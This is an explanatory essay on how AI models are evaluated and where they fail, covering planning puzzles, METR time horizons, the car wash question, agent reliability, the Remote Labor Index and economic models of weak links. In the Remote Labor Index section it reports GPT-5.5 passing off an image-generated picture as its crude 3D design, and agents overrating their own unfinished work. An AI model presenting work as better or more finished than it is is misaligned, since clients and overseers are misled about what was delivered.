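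The model may fail because it loses track of where the pieces are. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) attributes the Blocksworld failures of earlier models partly to this and partly to poor recovery after a move that makes a later step impossible.

### How long a task can a model finish?

Puzzles are a narrow test of whether errors add up. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, covers software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it should succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it should succeed four times in five. Both horizons refer to the person's time, and the model is usually several times faster on tasks it completes.

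*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. That supports the case for correction, but the horizons alone don't show how much each contributed.

To find the horizons, METR fits a curve to each model's results:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

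Here t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

On the older version of the task suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. If it had failed at a constant rate per minute of human work, its success rate would have halved with every additional 4 hours 49 minutes of that work, and its 80% horizon would have been about 93 minutes.

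| Human time for the task | Success on the fitted curve | Success at a constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% | 99.8% |
| 27 minutes | 80% | 94% |
| 93 minutes | 66% | 80% |
| 4 h 49 min | 50% | 50% |
| 19 h 16 min | 31% | 6% |

The fitted curve predicts more failures for Opus 4.5 on short tasks, and more successes on very long ones, than a constant failure rate would. Better recovery could explain some of this, since a long task leaves more time to notice an error. It could also be because tasks of the same length differ greatly in how hard they are for a model. METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

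With enough attempts, GPT-5 could therefore pass about two thirds of those tasks at least once, but would pass only about one third every time. Random slips can explain the mixed results, but the tasks it always failed may require something it could not do.

The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons also depends on the formula used to fit the curve. The formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make the whole curve shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. In a March analysis of its modelling choices, METR (2026) changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, and the model's 50% horizon fell.

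| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon at a constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual results | 11 h 59 min | About 1 h 10 min | 3 h 51 min |
| Every task under 15 minutes passed | 9 h | Over 2 h | 2 h 54 min |

Much of the gap for Opus 4.6 therefore comes from its results on short tasks and how the curve fits them. Errors in the human times have a similar effect. METR estimates that 80% of individual people's times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length. If some tasks are much shorter or longer than their labeled lengths, success appears to depend less on length than it really does. Correcting for this might lower Opus 4.6's 50% horizon to between seven and eight hours, though METR considers the size of the correction very uncertain.

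The choice of tasks matters more than any of these adjustments. In January, METR (2026) introduced a larger task suite, which raised its estimate of Opus 4.5's 50% horizon by 11% and GPT-5's by 55%. These figures predate a later correction to the method. The suite has only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and the true horizon could often be twice or half the published value. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. By August it had added no newer model.

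*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a forum post, describes a test of a later model on a different set of tasks, with no written reasoning allowed. It roughly estimates Astra's 50% horizon at between 8 minutes and an hour, and notes large gains on puzzles and other tasks that require several steps of reasoning. These results aren't comparable with METR's figures, but they suggest that Astra's progress does not come only from writing longer chains of reasoning.

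### Missing ability, unreliable execution or a bad test?

The early Blocksworld results suggest that the models tested probably lacked the ability to plan from unfamiliar rules. Models that solved more than half the problems solved almost none when only the names changed. Random slips can't explain that drop, because the renamed problems didn't need longer plans.

For the reasoning models of 2025, unreliable execution fits the Tower of Hanoi results better than ignorance of the method. A model that can write a correct program for 15 disks but makes an illegal move with eight has trouble carrying out the method. Errors became more frequent with more disks, so the weakness may lie more in working memory than in planning. A flaw in the test explains the zero scores on impossible River Crossing puzzles, but not the failures on solvable ones.

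By 2026, the best models could plan about as well as specialised software when someone had written down every rule and action. Much real planning is less orderly. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that are harder to measure. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. An agent might fail such a task because it planned poorly or because it misunderstood what someone wanted, and a pass-or-fail score doesn't distinguish between the two.

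Execution errors should count less against a model when a program could carry out the plan instead. A model that slips while listing 255 moves can avoid the problem by writing code, just as a person would use a calculator for a long sum. That won't work for a negotiation or a difficult repair, where each step depends on how the last one turned out. The model has to keep track of the situation and revise the plan itself, so its errors in these tasks should count much more.

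## Does failing an easy task show that an ability is missing?

A model that writes a correct program for the Tower of Hanoi but then makes an illegal move while listing the steps has an ability that it doesn't always show. Cognitive scientists call the ability competence and its use on a particular occasion performance, a distinction the linguist Noam Chomsky drew in 1965. Either can occur without the other. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), by the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf, gives the examples of a student who passes a test by cheating and one who knows the subject but fails because of anxiety.

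The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to AI in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). He asked how to tell whether a machine's strange failures reflect a deep difference from people or are only superficial. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives examples of superficial failures on false-belief tests, which check whether someone understands that another person can believe something untrue. A child may fail because she misunderstands the question's wording. A model that has completed only the first stage of training may fail because it can't answer in the required format, even if the probabilities it assigns to different answers show that it has the ability.

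### Different rules for people and machines

Evaluators often doubt a model's successes, for instance because it may have seen the questions in training, but take its failures at face value. Millière and Rathkopf regard this unequal treatment as a sign of anthropocentric bias unless evaluators can justify it. They suspect it comes from a reasonable wish to avoid anthropomorphism, or crediting models with human-like abilities on too little evidence. But they don't think anthropocentric bias is a good way to correct for anthropomorphism.

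Evaluators can also be too generous to people. The philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the word "anthropofabulation" for comparing animals or machines with an inflated picture of human ability. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, he says that critics of AI have examined machines' performance sceptically but have paid little attention to how they choose and score the human comparison. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives an example from grammar tests, where an evaluator might demand near-perfect scores from a model before crediting it with human-like grammar, but dismiss people's mistakes as slips.

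These arguments support equal treatment, but they don't show that any particular failure is superficial. Anyone can excuse a failure by saying that the model had the ability. To make that claim testable, an evaluator has to say what got in the way and show that the model succeeds without it.

Four follow-up tests can help.

| Follow-up | Result that suggests a slip | Result that suggests a missing ability |
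|---|---|---|
| Ask the same question again | Mostly right answers | Wrong answers every time |
| Reword the question or change its details | Errors on a few versions | Errors on most versions |
| Allow more reasoning | Far fewer errors | Little change |
| Change a fact so that the right answer changes | The model's answer changes too | The answer stays the same |

No single result is conclusive. A model that guesses on a two-option question has a 99.9% chance of being right at least once in ten tries, so an occasional success shows very little. Consistent failure doesn't always mean ignorance either. A model that knew nothing would be right about half the time, so one that is always wrong must be responding to something misleading.

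### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam*, the test with the steaming coffee mugs, applies the first three follow-ups to questions that most people find easy. Kelly and colleagues, at Google, started from elementary errors that people had shared on social media and wrote similar new questions. Each had to be easy to explain, solvable without expertise, and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. In one question, the model must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a picture of a neon sign. The final test has 544 questions, in 136 families of four related questions.

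The top five of the 18 models tested got 96% to 98% of answers right on a single try. They also scored 100% on family pass@4, so they did not fail completely on any family of related questions. The stricter family pass^4 requires a model to succeed consistently across repeated runs and related questions. On that measure, the top five scored between 80.5% and 92.4%, averaging 85.8%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the two family scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

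Random, independent slips would produce the following strict scores, depending on how many answers a model has to get right in each family.

| Accuracy on one try | Four answers per family | 16 answers per family |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 85% | 52% |
| 97% | 89% | 61% |
| 98% | 92% | 72% |

The reported strict score of 80.5% is too low to come from one answer to each of the four questions in a family, although the reported scores look close to the middle column. A model that gets 4% of its answers wrong would fail at most 16% of families, even if every error fell in a different family, so it would score at least 84%. Rounding in the published accuracy could lower that minimum only to 82%. The strict score must therefore depend on more than four answers per family.

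If a family's result depends on 16 answers, four for each version of the question, the top five models passed many more families than they would have if their errors were random, so the errors must cluster in certain families. A model with 97% accuracy makes about one error for every two families. If all its errors fall in the 14% of families that it fails, each of those contains three or four wrong answers on average. A model could produce this pattern by nearly always failing one version of a question and passing the other three.

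None of these scores estimates how often models fail at everyday tasks, because Kelly and colleagues kept an initial question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. One error in 20 answers was therefore enough. This filter also puts those five models at a slight disadvantage against the others, since a chance error by one of them may be the only reason some questions were kept.

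Visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers. That share depends partly on how many questions include a picture, but Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped far less with visual questions than with text and symbols. This makes many of the visual errors look more like a real weakness than carelessness. If a model misreads the colour of a letter, thinking longer about what to do with that colour won't correct the mistake.

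### The car wash question

In February 2026, a question much like Weeraman's about the repair shop spread on social media. The question was whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash a car. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there.

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich reports that Opper, a company that provides access to AI models, asked 53 models to choose between walking and driving. On a single try, 42 gave the wrong answer, walking. When Opper asked each model ten more times, five were always right, 15 were sometimes right and 33 were never right. A model that guessed at random would get all ten wrong only about one time in a thousand, so most of the 33 were clearly not guessing.

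Some of the right answers rested on poor reasoning. Perplexity's Sonar first recommended driving, which was correct, but argued that walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. In the next ten runs it made much the same argument but recommended walking.

Opper also had 10,000 people answer the question, and 71.5% said drive. Wunderlich concludes that GPT-5, which was right seven times out of ten, was about as reliable as the average person. But the two figures measure different things. GPT-5 changed its answer from one run to the next, while the human result could mean that about seven people in ten would say drive every time. Some participants may also have tapped a button without reading carefully.

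*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) attributes the models' error to salience bias, in which an obvious cue such as "50 meters" outweighs an unstated requirement. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar explanation in *The Model Says Walk*. If a model accounted for the need to bring the car, the distance shouldn't affect its answer. They measured how strongly seven open-weight models favoured "walk" over "drive" at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For comparison, they asked about a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense over short distances.

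In all seven models, the preference for walking fell with distance in a similar way on both trips. The need to bring the car lowered the preference by a roughly constant amount:

preference for walking = effect of distance + effect of needing the car

Six of the models preferred walking at short distances and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving at every distance, but mainly because its underlying preference for walking was weak. For coffee 10 metres away, it favoured walking by odds of only about 2.5 to 1, and needing the car shifted the odds to about 5 to 1 for driving. In Opper's test, where models also had to give their reasoning, it chose driving in only one of ten runs, so its answer depends heavily on the form of the question.

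### Right answers for the wrong reason

A model that always recommends driving would get the car wash question right without understanding it. Li and colleagues therefore suggest also asking whether to drive there to buy a gift card, in which case walking is better. They built 100 pairs of questions in which a small change, such as replacing a couch with a lamp, removes the hidden requirement and reverses the right answer. Changing a question this way is the fourth follow-up in the table above.

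The score is how often a model chooses the more demanding option, such as driving, when the requirement applies, minus how often it chooses that option when the requirement does not.

| | Requirement applies | Requirement removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 88 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 82 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 61 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 41 points |
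| Human raters | 96.5% | 9.8% | 87 points |

(The differences come from unrounded scores.)

Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement but came fourth of the ten models on the difference, because it often acted on requirements that weren't there. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro beat the human raters. The human result is somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues kept only questions on which the raters largely agreed.

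The tested models date from July 2026. When an unstated requirement applied, the models on average chose the right option at least 92% of the time for most kinds of requirement, but only 73% of the time when something had to be physically present. They said to drive only 46% of the time on average when asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car. So the car wash question is part of a wider weakness, though the models handle many other unstated requirements well.

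In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on the question from 0% to 85% by instructing it to set out the situation, task, action and result before answering. Adding background details, such as the car's model and where it was parked, raised the score only to 30%. This suggests that the model knew enough to answer but usually didn't use that knowledge.

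However, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that the same instructions gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a perfect score in 100 trials on their own, but only 0% and 30% inside two longer prompts. Instructions might also make a model favour driving in general, which the car wash question alone can't show. Li and colleagues tried three kinds of instructions on four models, and only one of the twelve combinations clearly improved the difference score, by about four points.

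Two later polls on Opper's website still found a majority for walking. In *I want to wash my car*, 36 of 49 votes were for walking, including one from GLM-5, which had been right eight times out of ten in February. The smaller poll, *I Want to Wash My Car*, had 22 votes for walking and 12 for driving, but it included small models such as GPT-5.4 Mini. None of these results shows how the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra, would do on pairs of questions.

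### Are agents becoming more consistent?

Inconsistency also affects agents. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information online and working with files. In τ-bench, an agent handles requests from simulated airline customers. The researchers ran each task five times, reworded its instructions in five ways and introduced technical faults such as failed tool calls.

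Accuracy rose substantially over those two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Agents often failed tasks they had completed before, even though the researchers had turned off random sampling where they could. Most agents handled technical faults well, but many were still sensitive to harmless rewording.

The reliability score deliberately excludes accuracy, so the comparison is easy to misread. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)².

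| Success rate on a task | Consistency | Chance of five successes in five runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0% |
| 20% | 0.36 | 0.03% |
| 50% | 0 | 3% |
| 80% | 0.36 | 33% |
| 100% | 1 | 100% |

An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent, because consistency measures only how often repeated attempts at a task have the same outcome. An agent whose success rate rises from 20% to 80% on every task is no more consistent than before, although it is about a thousand times more likely to succeed five times in a row. Agents may therefore have become much more dependable over the past two years even if their consistency scores rose only slightly. Low consistency does show that many failures are on tasks the agent can sometimes do.

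Rabanser and colleagues also asked agents how confident they were after each task. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, but users also need to know which results to doubt. To measure this, the researchers paired successes with failures and counted how often the agent was more confident about the success. Agents generally got better at this on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the latest models did worse than older ones.

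An agent can also fail a task because the test contains an error. If it solves the task but is marked wrong because the answer key is wrong, it looks both incapable and overconfident. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. Agents were more accurate on those 26 tasks than on the full set, and their confidence matched their results better.

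The study covers only two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and its newest models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, now have successors. Its results are stronger evidence that accuracy and consistency can improve at different rates than they are evidence of how reliable the best agents are now.

### Human slips and illusions

People also fail easy questions they know how to answer. In 1981, the psychologists Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Most said two, even though they knew the ark was Noah's. As in the car wash question, a familiar-looking question suggests an answer before people notice the detail that matters.

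Another example is a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents. Shane Frederick reported in 2005 that a third of about 3,400 people, most of them university students, got this puzzle and two similar ones all wrong. Nearly all of those who failed must have known enough arithmetic to check the answer of 10 cents, since that only requires adding $1.10 for the bat and 10 cents for the ball, which makes $1.20.

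Visual illusions are more persistent. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads on one point outwards and those on the other point inwards. The lines still look unequal on the tenth viewing, when the arrowheads are longer, and after someone has measured them. Judged by the first three follow-up tests, people would seem to lack the ability to compare lengths. Yet they judge most lengths well, and anyone who has learned about the illusion can use a ruler instead of trusting the impression.

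### Which failures should count heavily?

A failure is strong evidence against an ability when it persists after repetition and extra reasoning, it affects many versions of a task, and the model doesn't notice it. If any of these conditions is missing, the model or its user can work around the failure. The model can retry after a random error, and the user can rephrase a question if only one wording causes the error. A model that can tell it is probably wrong can ask for help or use a tool, as a person uses a ruler when they can't judge a length by eye.

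The 33 models that never answered the car wash question correctly in February met the repetition part of the first condition. The 2026 tests on pairs of questions show that such errors extend to other cases where an object has to be present. Since the models usually did well with other kinds of requirements, the errors should count against their grasp of everyday physical situations, but much less against their general reasoning. Visual errors in *Humanity's First Exam* deserve more weight than errors on its text questions, because extra reasoning removes fewer of the visual ones.

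A slip on one odd question should count very little by itself. But a model could have thousands of unrelated weaknesses, each too narrow to matter alone, that together make it fail often enough to be a poor general intelligence. To check for this, evaluators need to test the model on a representative sample of the tasks people do, rather than on a collection of questions that models have already failed.

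Even on the same questions, a strict score can fail to distinguish slips from missing abilities. Suppose two models each answer 100 families of questions, with 16 answers per family, and each gives 32 wrong answers. Model A makes one error in each of 32 families, while model B gets all 16 answers wrong in two families.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on one try | 98% | 98% |
| Families with at least one right answer | 100% | 98% |
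| Families with every answer right | 68% | 98% |

B has a far better strict score, but only B seems to lack an ability. A can do everything in the test but isn't dependable in a third of the families. An employer who knew B's two weak areas could avoid using it there and might prefer it to A. B's two complete failures should still count for more than A's 32 slips when judging how general each model's abilities are.

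## Which abilities and failures predict performance in real work?

An employer who has to choose a model doesn't need weights that reflect human intelligence. She needs to know which scores predict the results she cares about, such as projects that clients accept. An empirical weighting starts from a result of this kind and looks for the weights that predict it best:

predicted result = b₀ + b₁s₁ + b₂s₂ + … + bₙsₙ

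Here s₁ to sₙ are a model's ability scores, and b₀ to bₙ are weights fitted by regression to make the prediction errors as small as possible.

Psychologists have long studied which abilities predict people's job performance. In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter put the correlation between general mental ability and job performance at 0.51. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier researchers had over-corrected for flaws in their data, and put it at 0.31. Squaring these correlations shows that general mental ability accounts for about 26% of the differences in performance by the first estimate and 10% by the second. The estimates differ this widely even though the field has data on tens of thousands of workers.

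Nobody seems to have measured well which abilities and failures predict language models' performance in real work. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, expect models that score higher on work-like tests to be more useful, but they don't test this. Estimating a separate weight for each ability is also hard when abilities rise together. If two benchmarks have a correlation of r across models, the uncertainty in each one's weight is 1/√(1 − r²) times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. At 0.82, the mean correlation in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, a researcher would need about three times as many models to reach the same precision. And if every model scores 0 on memory storage, a regression can't estimate its weight.

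Few researchers have measured AI performance in real work on a large scale. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers on over 6,000 text-based tasks. They found that AI has improved gradually across a broad range of tasks, with little sign of sudden jumps on a few. That suggests a single overall score may predict performance in text-based work fairly well. But they included only tasks that a language model could attempt, so their finding is weak evidence about the work that models are worst at.

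### Two tests of professional work

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both compare a model's work with a professional's, and they gave very different results. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks. In one, the model acts as an account manager at a medical equipment maker and has to prepare a quote for a possible client, using a price list and standards that it must find online.

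*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses projects that freelancers had already been paid to complete. One project, a 3D model of a set of earbuds with five animations of its features, took the freelancer 60 hours. Dan Hendrycks, who led the work on the ten-ability score, is also an author.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, written for the test | 240, from real freelance work |
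| Typical output | Documents and spreadsheets | Designs, 3D models, video, audio |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Passing standard | Experts prefer the model's work or call it a tie | A reasonable client would accept it as at least as good as the freelancer's |
| Top score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% |

GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% combines the 60% of comparisons it won and the 14% it tied. It lost the other 26%. A second professional of equal skill would win as often as they lost, so with the same share of ties they would score 57% under the same rules. GPT-5.2 Pro was ahead of the experts on these tasks. On the Remote Labor Index, the ordinary GPT-5.2 scored 2.5%.

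Scores on the index have since risen quickly. In mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, published in November, reports 41.3% for that model, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 17.9% for Fable 5.1. These scores correspond to 99, 51, 50 and 43 of the 240 projects, so Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra differ by one project.

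Anthropic doesn't name the graders on its page, which matters because AI graders are far too generous on this test. The Center for AI Safety built an AI grader that opens the files and inspects them as a client would, and tuned it to match human judgments of earlier models. That grader still passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human graders had passed 6.25%. It ranked the models in nearly the right order, though, so an AI grader can be used to compare models even when its pass rates are too high.

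Human grading also has weaknesses. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* decides each project by a majority of three evaluators and reports 94.4% agreement between evaluators. But agreement is easy when nearly all the work fails, since two evaluators who each failed 97% of projects at random would agree 94% of the time. Agreement will become a better check on the graders as more projects pass.

The index also has no score for a second freelancer. Even one as good as the first would sometimes produce slightly worse work, and so would fail some projects if the graders applied the standard strictly. A score of 41.3% therefore doesn't mean that Fable 5.2 has 41% of a freelancer's ability.

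### Why were the scores so far apart?

The length of the projects doesn't seem to explain the low scores on the Remote Labor Index, even though small errors add up over a long plan. The Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on projects that took people longer, and if anything did slightly better. These results fit poorly with time horizons, which assume that tasks that take people longer are harder for a model. Models couldn't do some jobs that are quick for a skilled person, such as transcribing music, yet they finished some coding and digital art projects that take people hours in minutes.

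The kind of work explains more of the gap. Mazeika and colleagues chose projects whose results people could judge by looking or listening, so their test leans toward design, video and audio. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, where language models are strongest. Both tests give the model all the information it needs in advance, so disorganized workplaces and vague clients can't explain the gap.

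Limited time and tools also lowered the early scores on the index. Brand and Burnham report that agents originally had an hour per project and little of the software the work required. By mid-2026 they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised drafts until it approved them or the budget ran out. The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% therefore reflects both better models and better harnesses, and the published scores don't separate the two.

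### Which failures sink projects?

Scale Labs classified the failures of the agents that took the test in 2025:

- 45.6% of failed projects were of poor quality, such as childlike drawings.
- 35.7% were incomplete, for example because a video stopped early or files were missing.
- 17.6% had technical faults, such as corrupt or empty files.
- 14.8% were inconsistent, as when a house changed shape between two views.

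The shares add up to more than 100% because a project could fail in several ways. Scale AI's *The Remote Labor Index* describes an agent that had to change the cut of the diamond in a client's picture of a ring. The agent ignored the picture and submitted two new rings, which didn't match each other. Agents did much better when they could create something new, such as a logo or a sound effect, than when they had to edit existing material or follow a detailed brief.

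Most of the failures involve seeing what is wrong with a piece of work, keeping its parts consistent or checking that it is finished. None of the four categories of failure is a lack of factual knowledge. In the ten-ability score, GPT-5 did far better on knowledge, writing and mathematics than on visual processing and working memory, and it completed only 1.67% of the freelance projects. This fits the idea that weak visual processing and working memory limited it, but results from one model aren't enough to tell which weakness mattered most.

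Newer models fail in less obvious ways. For a bathroom renovation, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture that was supposed to show its 3D design. It had made the picture with an image generator, and the actual 3D model was crude and had no textures. A client who looked only at the picture would have accepted the design.

Adding a second agent to criticise drafts also improved results. The Center for AI Safety found that agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work, so some projects probably failed because the agent stopped too early rather than because the work was beyond its abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues give no separate points for checking one's own work, though checking may be one of the more useful predictors of success on these projects.

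### A regression on four models

Anthropic's page gives four models' scores on the index and on nine other benchmarks, enough to show what a careless empirical weighting would look like. These are the correlations for five of the nine:

| Benchmark | Correlation with the Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|
| RoboDojo Sim (controlling simulated robots) | 0.98 |
| AutomationBench (business software) | 0.87 |
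| FrontierSWE v2 (coding) | 0.82 |
| OSWorld 2.1 (using a computer) | 0.69 |
| AA-Briefcase (knowledge work) | 0.62 |

The correlations depend heavily on one model, Fable 5.2, which came first on all nine benchmarks and was far ahead on the index. With only four models, even unrelated scores have about a one in twenty chance of a correlation above 0.9. If the correlations do hold, an employer choosing a model for freelance design work should look at its robot control before its knowledge work. That could be partly right, since 3D design and robot control both require an understanding of space.

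A model can excel at mathematics and still fail most freelance projects. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, but it failed about four in five of the freelance projects. Mathematics scores might still help predict index scores over several years, because newer models have improved at both.

### The O-ring model

In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart because a rubber seal, called an O-ring, failed in cold weather. The economist Michael Kremer named a model of production after it in 1993. A product takes n tasks, each with a quality q between 0 and 1, and its value is proportional to

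q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

If a system does nine tasks at 1.0 and a tenth at 0.3, the result is 0.3, although the average quality is 0.93. A system that did all ten tasks at 0.93 would reach 0.48. (The geometric mean discussed earlier has the same mathematical form.)

No fixed set of weights can describe such a system, because the value of improving one ability depends on the level of the others. Raising the weak task from 0.3 to 0.4 adds 0.1 to the result. Raising another task from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only 0.03 while the weak task is at 0.3, but would add 0.1 if the weak task were at 1.0. A regression like the one above gives each ability the same weight at every level.

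The model also helps explain why a language model can earn most of the marks for a job and still not finish it. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested six language models on 11 tasks that Epoch AI's staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The best two, Fable 5.1 and Astra, earned 65% of the marks on average. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, answer "not yet" to the question of whether the models could automate Epoch.

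Partial marks and client acceptance rates can change at very different speeds. Suppose a project has ten independent requirements and the client accepts the work only if it meets all ten.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance that the client accepts |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 84% | 17% |
| 92% | 43% |
| 99% | 90% |

An increase from 84% to 92% would be enough to produce a rise like the one from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 on the Remote Labor Index. So the acceptance rate can more than double in a few months without an equally large jump in ability. For the same reason, a model with a low acceptance rate may be close to being useful.

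Real clients are usually less strict than this. They may accept a logo with a slightly uneven curve, but not an empty file. The product is a good model for requirements that can ruin a project if unmet, while an average is better for those that only improve it slightly.

### Weak links in the economy

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, applies a similar idea to the whole economy. In his weak-link models, people need many goods and tasks together, and having more of one is a poor substitute for having too little of another. One simple version is

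total output = 1 / (a₁/x₁ + a₂/x₂ + … + aₙ/xₙ)

where x is how much of each task gets done and a is its initial share of the economy. With every x at 1, total output is 1. If AI made one task with a share of 2% unlimited and free, total output would rise by about 2%. If it did so for 90% of tasks, total output would rise tenfold and stop there. This is the same arithmetic as Amdahl's law, with tasks across the economy in place of parts of a job.

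Kremer's model is about quality, so one badly done task lowers the value of the rest, while Jones's is mainly about quantity, so tasks that machines can't do limit how much the others can add. A superhuman ability can't fully replace a missing one in either model, but a system can still create a lot of value before its weakest ability stops it from adding more.

Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, economists at the University of Toronto, add a worker who divides limited time among the tasks. When a machine takes over some of them, the worker can spend longer on the others and do them better. Suppose a worker has eight hours for two tasks, and the quality of each is the hours spent on it divided by eight. With four hours on each, the product of the two qualities is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If a machine does one task at a quality of only 0.4, the worker can give all eight hours to the other, and the product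 rises to 0.4 × 1 = 0.4.

In this example, output rises by 60%, although the machine does its task worse than the worker did. A system can therefore be well worth paying for even if people do every task better than it does.

This is also the main reason the O-ring model doesn't imply that jagged systems are of little use. If a person does the tenth task, the result rises from 0.3 to 1.0. The system becomes valuable without becoming more general, because the person supplies the ability it lacks. But the person has to know which task to take over, so a predictable gap is much less of a problem for an employer than scattered errors.

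### What happened to output?

Programming offers the most evidence from actual work, because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record what they do. He and colleagues (July 2026) reported that pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code) from 802 developers rose to 2.09 times their baseline. That is a large increase in activity, but it doesn't show that the software became twice as good or useful.

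Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) also measured later stages. AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise correspondingly. Amdahl's law would give a 30% increase in releases if coding had been about 36% of the work and became 2.8 times as fast while everything else took as long as before. This calculation is rough, because programmers might also be splitting their work into smaller changes or writing code that nobody needs, which would raise activity without making the work faster.

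The result of a regression on these data would usually depend on which outcome the researcher chose. Coding skill would probably get a high weight for predicting pull requests and a much lower one for predicting downloads, which also depend on whether anyone wants the product.

Agents' performance differs between stages of research in a similar way. Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave agents research questions from unpublished machine-learning papers. Agents using Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both of the resulting studies. Repeating one of the studies with GPT-5.6 Sol led to much the same result. Good engineering was evidently not enough, as the O-ring model would predict if some other part of the research was weak. Two studies are too few to establish how often this happens, and both models have stronger successors.

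### Faster research at Anthropic

METR's report of 5 November 2026 has the strongest evidence so far that AI can speed up a complex job as a whole. Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that they estimated Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast by October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. They were confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

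Employees' own estimates were much higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the company's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive on average. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, partly because staff gave them with little thought. Even if they were accurate, one person's productivity isn't the same as the company's, since researchers who write code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for a training run to finish.

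AI mostly assisted the researchers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, summarised METR's view that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. People and models therefore doubled Anthropic's pace together, with people still supplying some of the abilities the work requires.

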